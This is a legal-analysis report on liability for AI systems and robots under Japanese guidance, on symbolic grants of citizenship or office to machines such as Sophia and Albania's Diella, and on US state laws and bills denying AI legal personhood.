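METI applies the approach to a case involving a self-driving cart in a warehouse. The cart weighs 300 kilograms, can carry another 500 and moves at about walking pace. A logistics company bought several after assessing the risks and uses them among its workers. When a forklift hits a worker, Japanese courts usually hold both the driver and the employer liable. The cart has no driver, which leaves the manufacturer and the logistics company as the parties that could be liable.

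METI thinks the robot can count as a substitute for human judgment. The robot lets the warehouse run at night with very few staff, and it can be at least as safe as a forklift within the limits set by the risk assessment. That assessment is important to METI's argument, and METI describes it as a legal requirement. But under Article 28-2 of the Industrial Safety and Health Act, the employer only "shall endeavor" to take the measures the assessment shows are necessary.

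The hardest question is what makes such a robot defective. A court could compare its accident rate with that of similar warehouses, or ask whether a forklift driver would have avoided the accident. METI thinks both comparisons are useful but not enough, because there is too little accident data on these robots and a forklift is a different machine. METI therefore also asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident, the test the Tokyo safety engineers had used for their certificates.

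Suppose a worker walks into a warehouse robot's path, and the robot brakes too late and injures him because a bug present at delivery made it miscalculate its stopping distance. METI thinks a court would very probably find a design defect and make the manufacturer pay, because a design without the bug was possible and the logistics company could hardly prepare for the failure of a basic safety function. A fall in warehouse accidents since the robots arrived would help the manufacturer, but probably not enough. However, METI does not regard every bug as a defect, since complex software always has some.

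**Dirty sensors.** The manufacturer warned that dirt makes the sensors less sensitive and explained how to clean them. The logistics company did not clean them, and the robot detected a worker too late. The company has probably breached its duty to keep its employees safe. The manufacturer should have foreseen that some customers would not clean the sensors, so METI asks whether the robot had a safeguard, such as an alarm for reduced sensitivity. If it did, the manufacturer is unlikely to be liable.

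In one case METI considers, a worker hurrying to fix a problem carries a large stepladder sideways on his shoulder. The robot's image recognition does not identify the unusual shape as a person, so the robot does not slow down early. When he suddenly steps in front of it, the emergency brakes work, but there is not enough distance left to stop. METI thinks a design defect is unlikely, provided the manufacturer had tested and improved the AI as far as was reasonable and had explained its limits. The logistics company may be liable for failing to stop the robots while staff dealt with the problem.

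In all three accidents, the court can reduce the damages if the worker was careless, for example by ignoring the company's procedures. Workers' accident insurance covers some losses, such as medical bills, in any case. It would matter most if the manufacturer had built a sound robot and the logistics company had taken every reasonable precaution, because the injured worker would then probably have no claim against either. A visitor to the warehouse would be worse off, because the insurance is for employees.

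**A faulty update.** The robot is sound on delivery, but a later update introduces the same stopping-distance bug. The worker can sue the manufacturer under Article 709 if he can prove negligence. He would prefer product liability, but Japanese law judges a product by its condition at the time of delivery. The study group could not agree on what follows:

- Some members would count the update only if the robot already had a defect on delivery that made an update necessary.
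- Others would count all updates up to the last one, because everyone expects such a robot to receive them and the manufacturer carries them out. On this view, each update in effect delivers the robot's software again.

The second view is better for victims and fits how manufacturers now sell robots, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "delivery". The EU avoided this problem with a directive that keeps manufacturers responsible for updates under their control. Japan would probably need a similar amendment or a Supreme Court ruling to get the same certainty.

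The robot has a language model that diagnoses faults and displays advice on a screen. When the battery overheats, the robot blocks charging, but the language model misdiagnoses the problem as a faulty temperature sensor and displays advice to turn off the block. A worker does so, and the battery catches fire and burns the logistics company's goods.

METI thinks the Product Liability Act can apply even if the language model runs on a remote server, because the manufacturer supplies it as part of the robot. If the manufacturer presented the diagnoses as reliable, a court would compare them with an ordinary technician's advice, and the robot's advice would very probably fall short. If the manufacturer presented them only as suggestions and explained that they might be wrong, the bad advice alone would not be a defect. In both cases, the manufacturer might still be liable for letting an untrained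 worker switch off a safety function. The logistics company might recover only part of its loss if it had not taught its staff to question such advice.

METI warns against applying these results to every robot. A warehouse is a closed space with trained staff and a layout the company controls. A delivery robot on a pavement operates near children and elderly people who have had no training, so a court may expect it to be safer than a warehouse robot.

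### Proving the case

The injured worker has to prove a defect or negligence, but the companies hold most of the evidence. He can ask the court to order them to produce documents. If a company in the lawsuit refuses, the court may accept his account of the documents' contents. The companies will probably object that the documents contain trade secrets, and the court then weighs the harm of disclosure against his need for the evidence.

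Japanese courts have sometimes presumed a defect when a product went wrong in ordinary use. METI thinks they could do this for robots too, but it is harder to tell when an autonomous robot has gone wrong. A cart that suddenly charges across an empty floor for no reason is plainly behaving abnormally, but one that swerves around a fallen box and hits someone may have been working as designed. The study group thought the law needed a doctrine that dealt directly with technical complexity. The EU's directive has such a doctrine in the presumptions of Article 10(4).

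Causation can also be difficult to prove. METI gives the example of a company that inspects products for foreign objects with an AI system that detects 70% of them, when it should have used one that detects 90%. Out of 100 objects, the weaker system misses 30 and the better one misses 10. If the better system would have found everything the weaker one found, it would also have found 20 of the 30 missed objects. When one of those 30 injures someone, there is therefore a two in three chance that the better system would have caught it, but the injured person cannot know whether it would have.

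Japanese courts require proof to "a high degree of probability", and a two-in-three probability may not be enough. In lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some courts awarded damages in proportion to the probability that a claimant had the disease. The same method would give this victim two thirds of his loss. METI expects courts to use it rarely, though members of the study group did not rule it out where statistics are the only evidence.

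### AI agents

METI only briefly discusses AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. It considers the technology and the methods for managing its risks too unsettled for detailed conclusions.

Its example is a company that sells online courses and lets an agent answer most customer enquiries. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a particular course. The company's own records show that it does not, but the agent finds general information about the subsidy on the internet, tells her the course is eligible and encourages her to buy it. She enrols and then discovers the mistake.

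The possible defendants are the company that sold the course and the company that developed the agent. If the agent was good enough to replace human staff, the seller's duty is to set up and run the service properly. A court would ask how the agent came to give this answer and whether the seller should have passed such an important question to a human. Telling customers clearly that an AI system writes the answers and can be wrong would count in the seller's favour.

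If the agent was not accurate enough for that, the seller should have used it only to help its employees. The seller might then be liable because an employee relied on the wrong answer, or because it had too few people checking. The developer's liability would depend on whether it designed the agent to handle outside information properly and explained the risks to the seller.

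## Robots given citizenship, residence or public office

South Korea and Japan placed delivery robots in existing legal categories so that traffic rules would apply to them. Some officials have also given machines honours normally reserved for people. In 2010 the Japanese city of Nanto issued a family record for Paro, a robot seal. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that the robot Sophia was a citizen, and a Tokyo ward gave a chatbot a residence certificate. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system, Diella, as a member of his cabinet. The clearest legal document in these cases is the presidential decree on Diella, which makes the prime minister responsible for the system.

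### Sophia's Saudi citizenship

Sophia is a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, a company in Hong Kong. On 25 October 2017 it appeared on stage in Riyadh at the Future Investment Initiative, a conference for international investors. The panel's moderator, the American journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, told it, "You have been awarded the first Saudi citizenship for a robot," according to Oman Observer's *Saudi first to grant a robot citizenship* (2017). He said the panel had "just learnt" this. The robot then thanked the kingdom.

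The government confirmed the robot's citizenship in a press release, which elEconomista's *Saudi Arabia First Country to Grant a Robot Citizenship* (2017) reproduces. The release credits its photograph of the robot to the Center for International Communication, part of the Ministry of Culture and Information. But a press office cannot grant citizenship, which the interior ministry handles, and Sorkin did not mention a decision by that ministry or a royal order.

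Sophia could not have met the ordinary requirements for Saudi citizenship. The nationality law broadly requires a foreign applicant to be an adult of sound mind with a lawful income, to have lived legally in the kingdom for ten consecutive years, and to know Arabic. Hanson Robotics had first switched Sophia on in 2016, and the robot gave its speech in English. The king can grant citizenship by royal order to people who do not meet these conditions, but he would still have to settle how an object owned by a company can be a citizen, a question that had never come up under the law.

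A new Saudi citizen can get a passport and a national identity card, live in the kingdom without a residence permit, and own property there under the rules for citizens. He must obey Saudi law and normally needs permission to hold a second nationality. Because he is a human being, nobody can own him, and killing him is a crime.

Sophia does not seem to have received any of this. Hanson Robotics continued to own the robot and exhibit it around the world. The company could have sold Sophia to a museum or taken it apart, like any of its other equipment. A visitor injured by the robot at a trade fair would still have had to claim from the company or the organisers, since citizenship does not by itself make a robot a legal person.

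Saudi Arabia gave Sophia citizenship for publicity. The conference was promoting Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan for its economy. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* (2017), citing another ministry press release, reported that the government had announced NEOM, a $500 billion business zone, the day before Sophia's appearance, and that robotics would be "a big feature" of it. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a Middle East specialist at Rice University, told WGBH (2017) that the crown prince wanted to persuade foreign investors that Saudi Arabia was changing. Sophia was already famous and had appeared on the cover of Elle and on Jimmy Fallon's show.

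Many people compared the robot's treatment with that of Saudi women. Sophia appeared in public without a headscarf or a male guardian. In October 2017 a Saudi woman still needed a guardian's permission to get a passport or travel abroad, and women were banned from driving until June 2018. A Saudi woman married to a foreigner could not automatically pass her citizenship to her children.

Other critics pointed to migrant workers, who make up a large share of Saudi Arabia's population. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depended on an employer. Even people who had spent their whole lives in the country had little prospect of citizenship. The criticism is fair even if Sophia's citizenship meant nothing in practice, because the government presented citizenship as a prize for a machine while withholding it from people who needed it.

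That December, David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, said that Sophia would speak up for women's rights in Saudi Arabia. Since the company decides what the robot talks about, this was a promise about the company's own conduct. Ben Goertzel, then its chief scientist, said that Sophia did not have human-level intelligence and that it was not ideal for people to think it did, but that a smiling robot face gave audiences the feeling that such intelligence might be near.

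### Shibuya Mirai's residence certificate

On 4 November 2017, ten days after the Riyadh conference, Shibuya Ward in Tokyo made a chatbot called Shibuya Mirai a resident. Mirai, whose name means "future", has no body. People exchanged text messages with it on the app LINE, and its designers gave it the character of a talkative seven-year-old boy. *Tokyo Artificial Intelligence 'Boy' Shibuya Mirai Becomes World's First AI Bot* (2017) described the chatbot as having "official residence" in a ward of about 224,000 people.

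According to *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017), the ward had in fact issued a "special residence certificate". An ordinary certificate, by contrast, is a copy of an entry in the resident register, which a Japanese municipality must keep by law. The ward uses the register to draw up the electoral roll, run health insurance and notify parents when a child is due to start school. Japanese children start at six, so a real entry for Mirai should have led officials to ask who was responsible for sending the boy to school.

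The ward said it aimed to make local government more familiar to residents and hear more of their opinions. If a resident told the chatbot about a broken street light, the ward still had to fix it. The certificate gave neither the resident nor the chatbot any claim against anyone.

Japanese municipalities had been handing out such certificates for years. In 2003 a ward in Yokohama registered Tama-chan, a wild seal that had swum up a local river, and the city of Niiza registered the cartoon robot Astro Boy. Foreign residents of Japan protested over the seal, because the law at the time kept them out of the resident register even though they paid local taxes. The law changed in 2012, and municipalities began to register foreign residents.

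### Paro's family record

Paro is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and responds to touch and voices. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at the research institute AIST, designed it for people with dementia and others who might benefit from contact with an animal but cannot keep one. In November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, where Paro is made, reportedly presented it with a *koseki*, or family record, which named Shibata as its father.

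Nanto's family record for Paro was almost certainly a commemorative document that never entered the family register. A real family record has more legal weight than a residence certificate. It is the official proof of a Japanese person's birth, parents, marriage and nationality. Only Japanese citizens can have one of their own, so a genuine entry would have made Paro a Japanese citizen and given it a child's share of Shibata's estate. Causing an official to make a false entry in the register is also a crime in Japan.

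Paro is also a product line, and care homes and hospitals have bought thousands of the robots. Nobody takes the family record to mean that each one is Shibata's child. The rules that affect Paro treat it as a thing. American regulators, for example, class it as a medical device, so its maker has to meet safety requirements before selling it to nursing homes there. If a battery overheated and burned a patient, her family would sue the maker or the nursing home, and Paro's family record would not affect the case.

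### The decree on Diella

Diella, whose name means "sun", began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The Albanian Government launched it on 19 January 2025 and counted 972,000 interactions by September. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025). Its avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

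Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced in September 2025 that Diella would join his new cabinet. He promised that public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". News reports around the world then called Diella the first AI minister. These reports were better supported than those on Sophia, because the government's website calls Diella "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

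On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree. Article 2 of the decree, as quoted in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, gives Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella. Begaj then appointed 16 ministers in separate decrees, and Diella was not among them. When journalists asked him whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he avoided calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

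English versions of Article 2 differ on what Rama must set up. Euronews Albania has "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", while Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) has "Virtual Minister". Making Rama responsible for setting up either one does not give an AI system public office, although "Virtual Minister" sounds more like an appointment.

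The date is also unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes similar words from a decree of 19 September. This is probably the list of the new cabinet that the Albanian Government published when its ministers were sworn in. Each of the 16 ministers put a hand on the constitution and swore to carry out the duties of a member of the Council of Ministers. The list names Diella only in Rama's entry, as something for which he "assumes responsibility".

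The decree is legally binding, and no binding instrument is known for the other three grants. Begaj issued it when he appointed Rama prime minister, and it imposes a duty on Rama. If Diella fails, parliament can hold Rama to account and eventually remove him with a vote of no confidence, but it cannot do anything to Diella.

### What the constitution requires of a minister

Every member of Albania's Council of Ministers must be a natural person (a human being). DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) attributes this rule to Article 100 of the constitution. Article 103 is probably the better authority, because it lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, and only adult Albanian citizens are eligible. Under Article 100, a government decision is valid only if the prime minister and the minister who proposed it have signed it, which creates a practical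 difficulty for an AI minister. AI World also notes that the provisions on appointing ministers don't mention AI systems.

Diella's supporters answered this in parliament on 18 September with a video of the avatar. Its script said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*), and included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." The constitution may not mention flesh or blood, but it does refer to citizens. Before Diella could be a minister, Albania would have to make it a citizen or amend the constitution.

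Rama more or less conceded this when he introduced the video during his own speaking time, which a real minister would not need to use. He told members that Diella was in the president's decree "as part of my responsibility" and could address them only during that time, according to the Albanian Government.

Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. Parliament approved the government's programme with the votes of 82 of its 140 members. The list of ministers submitted to parliament did not include Diella, so the vote did not make the system a minister either.

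The opposition Democratic Party said that it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court. Its leader, Sali Berisha, accused the president of a serious violation of the constitution, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*. It is unclear whether the party filed the case, and no ruling seems to have followed. A decree appointing an AI system as a minister would very probably have been unconstitutional, but the government could reply that this one only gave Rama another responsibility, which a president may well be allowed to do.

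### What Diella has done since

For its first months in office, Diella mostly kept doing its old job. "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot, not an autonomous system," Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW in October 2025. He complained that nobody outside the government knew what data it relied on or who maintained it. A January 2026 *New York Times* article, reproduced by Alfapress, describes a system that helps people apply for public services online. This is useful in a country where officials used to take bribes for documents and appointments. According to the article, Diella would "soon" summarise bids for government contracts and assess which bidder was best qualified.

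By September 2025, e-Albania had issued 36,000 documents carrying Diella's digital seal. The seal does not give Diella legal powers of its own. In EU law, an electronic seal belongs to a legal person, such as a company or a public agency, which uses it to show where a document came from. Albania is not yet a member of the EU, but the same reasoning applies there, so a citizen with a faulty birth certificate has to take it up with the authority that issued it.

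The announcements about Diella have been more ambitious than the work. In October 2025 Rama said Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. He also said Diella would be physically present in parliament and television studios the following spring.

Diella has been the subject of two legal disputes. In one, the actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government. She says she never agreed to their use for a virtual minister (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies that it misused her likeness. Diella itself cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person.

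In the second, more serious dispute, prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, though prosecutors had not yet indicted them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. On 26 August police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors regard as a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted that the scandal came at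 the end of Diella's first year as anti-corruption minister.

The allegations also show how much corruption an AI evaluator could miss. An official can write a tender's requirements so that only one firm meets them, and the software will then correctly recommend that firm. Software that scores bids also would not have prevented a crime that prosecutors suspect, in which criminals kidnapped an entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

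On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised public procurement, in which a single body buys for many public institutions. The public broadcaster's report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), names "Minister Diella" as the presenter. Rama said that Diella would oversee the process, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama* (2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella, according to the announcement in 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

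"Oversee" could mean that the software flags suspicious bids for an official to check, or that it picks the winner. In August the government had still not fully explained which it intended. Suppose a builder in Durrës bids to repair a school, and the system ranks her second because it misreads the date on her insurance certificate. She would challenge the public body that awarded the contract, and would have no claim against Diella. If an official had reviewed the ranking, she could ask why he missed the mistake. If nobody had, her lawyer could argue that the public body had failed to make the decision the law required of it.

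DW says that the EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires a human to sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration. This overstates the Act, whose list of high-risk uses does not mention the evaluation of tenders. The Act also does not yet bind Albania, though the government has promised to align its laws with EU law as part of its application for membership.

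### Whether such ceremonies do any good

Rama has defended Diella mainly by citing its effect on officials. He said it automates some procedures, but that "the psychological pressure it exerts on people" to work quickly and get results matters more, as quoted in Periskopi's *Rama*. He expects AI ministers to become so common that they are no longer news. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

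The argument about access is reasonable, because people who would never read a notice about e-Albania have heard of Diella, and a chatbot with a name and a face may be less intimidating than a form. Shibuya had a similar aim for Mirai. But both governments could have had a friendly chatbot without giving it a title, and Diella handled most of a million interactions before it became a minister. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* also notes that the experiment seemed remote to people in rural areas with poor internet access.

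Supporters also say that a ceremony can start a public debate. Mady Delvaux gave a similar reason for raising electronic personality in the European Parliament. Sophia's citizenship did start a debate, but it was largely about Saudi women and migrant workers, which probably wasn't what the organisers wanted. In Albania, Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thinks Diella was a distraction. He told DW that the opposition argued about an avatar when it could have challenged the government's plans and its right to govern. He may overstate Diella's effect, since the opposition was already disputing the election result and might well have disrupted the session anyway.

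The main objection is that these titles mislead people about who is answerable. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" necessarily implies a physical person with responsibilities to citizens. The Lowy Institute quotes a description of Diella as "avatar democracy", in which accountability becomes a performance. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, concluded after two weeks that Diella was "not really part of the government". The group places Diella in a series of failed AI politicians that began in 2017, when a YouTuber petitioned to put the voice assistant Alisa on the ballot for Russia's presidential election. He does not seem to have submitted the candidacy.

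The harm a misleading title does depends on what the machine does. Nobody lost a right because Paro had a family record. Sophia's citizenship insulted many people, but it did not stop anyone from suing Hanson Robotics. Diella's title could do more harm because Diella handles people's documents and may soon help decide who gets public money. Responsibility is clear enough to a lawyer who reads Article 2 of the decree. But a small firm that loses a contract is more likely to have seen the avatar on television than to have read the decree, and may conclude that a computer made the decision and that there is no official to complain about.

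## American state laws that deny AI legal personhood

Four American states have passed exclusion statutes, laws declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Legislators had introduced similar bills in eight other states by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

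No AI system was a legal person in these states before the laws passed, so the laws did not take away any rights. Their main effect is to make it harder for a judge to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

### The wording of the four laws

The table quotes the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), and the caption of Tennessee's act from FastDemocracy's *HB 849*.

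| State | Operative words | Who has to apply them | What else they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | Not specified, so in practice any court or public body | Nonhuman animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | The term "person" "does not include" AI | Anyone interpreting the state's code | Animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects |
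| Utah | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Courts, the legislature, local councils, and other public bodies that make rules or decide disputes | Ten other categories, including land, bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals |
| Tennessee | The term "person" "does not include artificial intelligence" | Anyone interpreting the state's code | Algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines |

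None of the four laws has a penalty. A Utah judge who recognised a chatbot as a legal person would face no fine, but a higher court would probably overturn the ruling. The laws also place no duties on private individuals or the companies that build and run AI.

Idaho's legislature put its ban on AI legal personhood in the chapter of the state code on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit. If a café refused to pay the $2,000 it had promised for a logo designed by an AI agent, and the agent's owner sued in the agent's own name, an Idaho judge would have to dismiss the case.

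A Utah judge would have to do the same. Utah law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual", so the court could not treat the agent like a company either.

In North Dakota and Tennessee, the judge would first have to find the word "person" in the statute the claim relied on. North Dakota's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", according to the version of the code on Counsel Stack. Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's law only defines a word and does not prohibit granting personhood. A North Dakota judge could in theory recognise an AI system as a person under the common law, which judges develop through their rulings, though this is very unlikely. AI Frontiers is therefore only half right when it calls all four laws bans. In any of these states, the owner could avoid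 the problem by suing the café in his own name.

All four states still treat companies as legal persons, but Idaho and North Dakota had some trouble writing their bills to allow for this. Idaho's first bill denied personhood to "animals", which include human beings, and to inanimate objects, which might include companies. A few days later, the sponsor replaced it with a bill that specified "nonhuman" animals and protected any business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Read literally, the new clause might not protect companies founded later, but a court would almost certainly read it as protecting companies in general. An early version of North Dakota's bill listed corporations among the things that could not become persons, then exempted existing corporations in the next section.

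Tennessee's bill originally defined "life", "natural person" and "human being", which included the unborn from fertilisation. A Senate amendment removed all three definitions and kept only the one for "person", according to Legilist's *SB 837*. The law firm Orrick's tracker of state AI laws still lists the removed terms and gives the law's effective date as 23 April 2026.

### From rivers to chatbots

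The first three laws were mainly about animals and nature. Tammy Nichols, the Republican who sponsored Idaho's bill, told a committee that groups were using personhood to keep people from using natural resources. She said the farming industry had brought the issue to her. When asked whether it was causing problems in Idaho, she said it was not and called her bill "proactive".

Liebman went through the recordings of the hearings, where Nichols's examples included an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood to Florida from abroad, and a planned robot brothel in Texas whose owners were "getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". Liebman regards the sponsors' examples as apocryphal. A senator who supported the bill said of machines, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." The House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, according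 to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022).

Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's act, worried instead that groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress" and the state legislatures, as he told Bloomberg Law for *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. The House passed the final act 85 to 5, and the Senate passed it 47 to 0.

After Utah's bill passed the Senate on party lines, a national environmental group asked the governor to veto it, KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reported. He signed it in March 2024.

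Of the four laws, only Tennessee's deals exclusively with machines. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mentioned companies with AI chief executives, chatbots running for office, and teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. One sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". The new definition may help keep a chatbot off a ballot if the election law requires a candidate to be a "person", but it does not protect lonely teenagers, who can still talk to the same chatbots.

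### Bills that have not become law

Oklahoma came closest to becoming the fifth state with such a law. Its House passed House Bill 3546 by 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill would have denied personhood to AI systems and other inanimate objects, but it stalled in the Senate and the session ended. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told HPPR that he would look at ways to bring back some of his ideas (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

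In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Maynard did not think the order was an obstacle to his AI bills, since none of them regulated how businesses use AI. He is probably right about the personhood bill, because a law that only stops AI systems from becoming persons imposes no compliance costs on AI companies.

Washington's bill stems from a November 2024 vote in the city of Everett that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state representative introduced the bill to deny legal status to nonhuman entities, including AI. Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 categories. A second Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, is closer to Ohio's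 and declares AI systems "non-sentient".

None of these bills was among the four enacted laws that AI Frontiers counted on 1 September 2026. The regular sessions in all three states had ended by then, so the bills have very probably lapsed. Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 failed. It would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared that they are not conscious.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett's bill in Ohio, *H. B. No. 469*, is much longer than any of the enacted laws. It would add twelve sections (1357.01 to 1357.12) to the state's code. The bill had not become law by September 2026, and will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their two-year session ends on 31 December.

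The definitions in the first section are very broad. AI is any software or machine that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving", which probably includes a chess program and a satnav. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, not just someone who buys one.

Section 1357.02 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It also denies them any form of legal personhood and forbids anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware.

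Under section 1357.03, an AI system cannot be the spouse or domestic partner of a human being or another AI system, and any such marriage is void. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, asked whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. A court would very likely say yes, because the implant would be the AI system and the patient would still be a natural person. The broad definition of an AI system matters more in the later sections, which impose duties on owners.

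Section 1357.04 bars AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. If a haulage company in Toledo named an AI system as its chief executive, the appointment would be void. The company's human directors could still follow the system's advice on every decision.

An AI system also could not own property, including bank accounts and intellectual property. Section 1357.05 would give whatever the system earns to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation", but these may be three different people. If a California firm builds trading software, an Ohio bank offers it to customers and a customer makes $10,000 with it, the bill does not settle which of the three is entitled to the money, though their contracts probably would.

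### Who would pay under the Ohio bill

Section 1357.06 makes harm caused by an AI system "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", even if someone misused the system. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. They do not become liable just because a user or owner misused the system.

Suppose a dental practice in Columbus uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The chatbot tells a patient to stop taking her blood thinner before an extraction, and she has a stroke. The practice would be responsible because it used the AI, apparently even if it had been careful. This is close to strict liability for operators, which the EU has not enacted. To recover damages from the developer as well, the patient would probably have to prove negligence or a defect.

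The section works badly when the user is the victim. If a teenager harms himself after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, the developer could argue that the teenager is responsible for his own injury because he was the user who employed the chatbot. His parents could reply that the developer is also an "owner", because it created and operates the chatbot, or that the design was defective. The bill leaves courts to decide between these arguments.

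Section 1357.08 makes any attempt to hold the AI system itself liable void. The bill also has several provisions on safety:

- Owners must keep proper oversight of any AI system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. Failing to do so "may constitute negligence" (1357.07).
- Developers, manufacturers and owners must give priority to safety mechanisms, and "may" have to carry out risk assessments (1357.09).
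- Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability (1357.10).
- Owners and developers must promptly report incidents that cause death, serious injury or major property damage to "the relevant authorities", which the bill does not name (1357.12).

The bill sets no fines for breaking these rules. Its duties would matter mainly if an injured person sued and cited a breach as evidence of negligence.

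Section 1357.11 deals with a developer that runs its chatbot through a subsidiary with almost no money. A parent company does not normally pay its subsidiary's debts, and lawyers call an exception "piercing the corporate veil". Under the bill, someone harmed by a breach of its rules could reach the parent only by proving at least one of three things:

1. The group deliberately gave the subsidiary too little money, in order to avoid paying damages.
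2. It used its corporate structure to hide or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
3. The parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The evidence for any of these would mostly be in the group's own files.

### Personhood and consciousness

The bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin combine a rule that AI systems are not legal persons with a claim that they are not conscious. Neither follows from the other, since companies are legal persons without being conscious and dogs are conscious without being legal persons. None of the four enacted laws mentions consciousness. A Utah judge who accepted proof that a chatbot could feel pain would still have to refuse the chatbot legal personhood.

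A legislature can decide who is a legal person, but its vote has no effect on whether an AI system is conscious. Alexander and Simon compare AI with animals. The law does not allow anyone to marry a horse, and this did not require declaring that horses have no feelings. Ohio could likewise delete the words about sentience and keep its rules on marriage, property and liability.

Claggett seems to mean the declaration as a statement of fact. He has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". His reason is the doctrine that only human beings are made in God's image, so no experiment could change his conclusion. The declaration might be harmless if it were only a legal fiction. South Korea treats delivery robots as pedestrians without anyone believing that they are people on foot, and "for all purposes under the laws of this state" could work in the same way.

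Researchers are less certain. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but worries that officials may treat the question as closed. He compares the bills with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent.

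The comparison is weak because that amendment targeted an agency that funded research, and the state bills do not concern research funding. A declaration in Ohio's code is unlikely to stop a scientist in California from studying consciousness. It is still a bad idea for a legislature to settle a scientific question when it doesn't need to.

### The argument for exclusion

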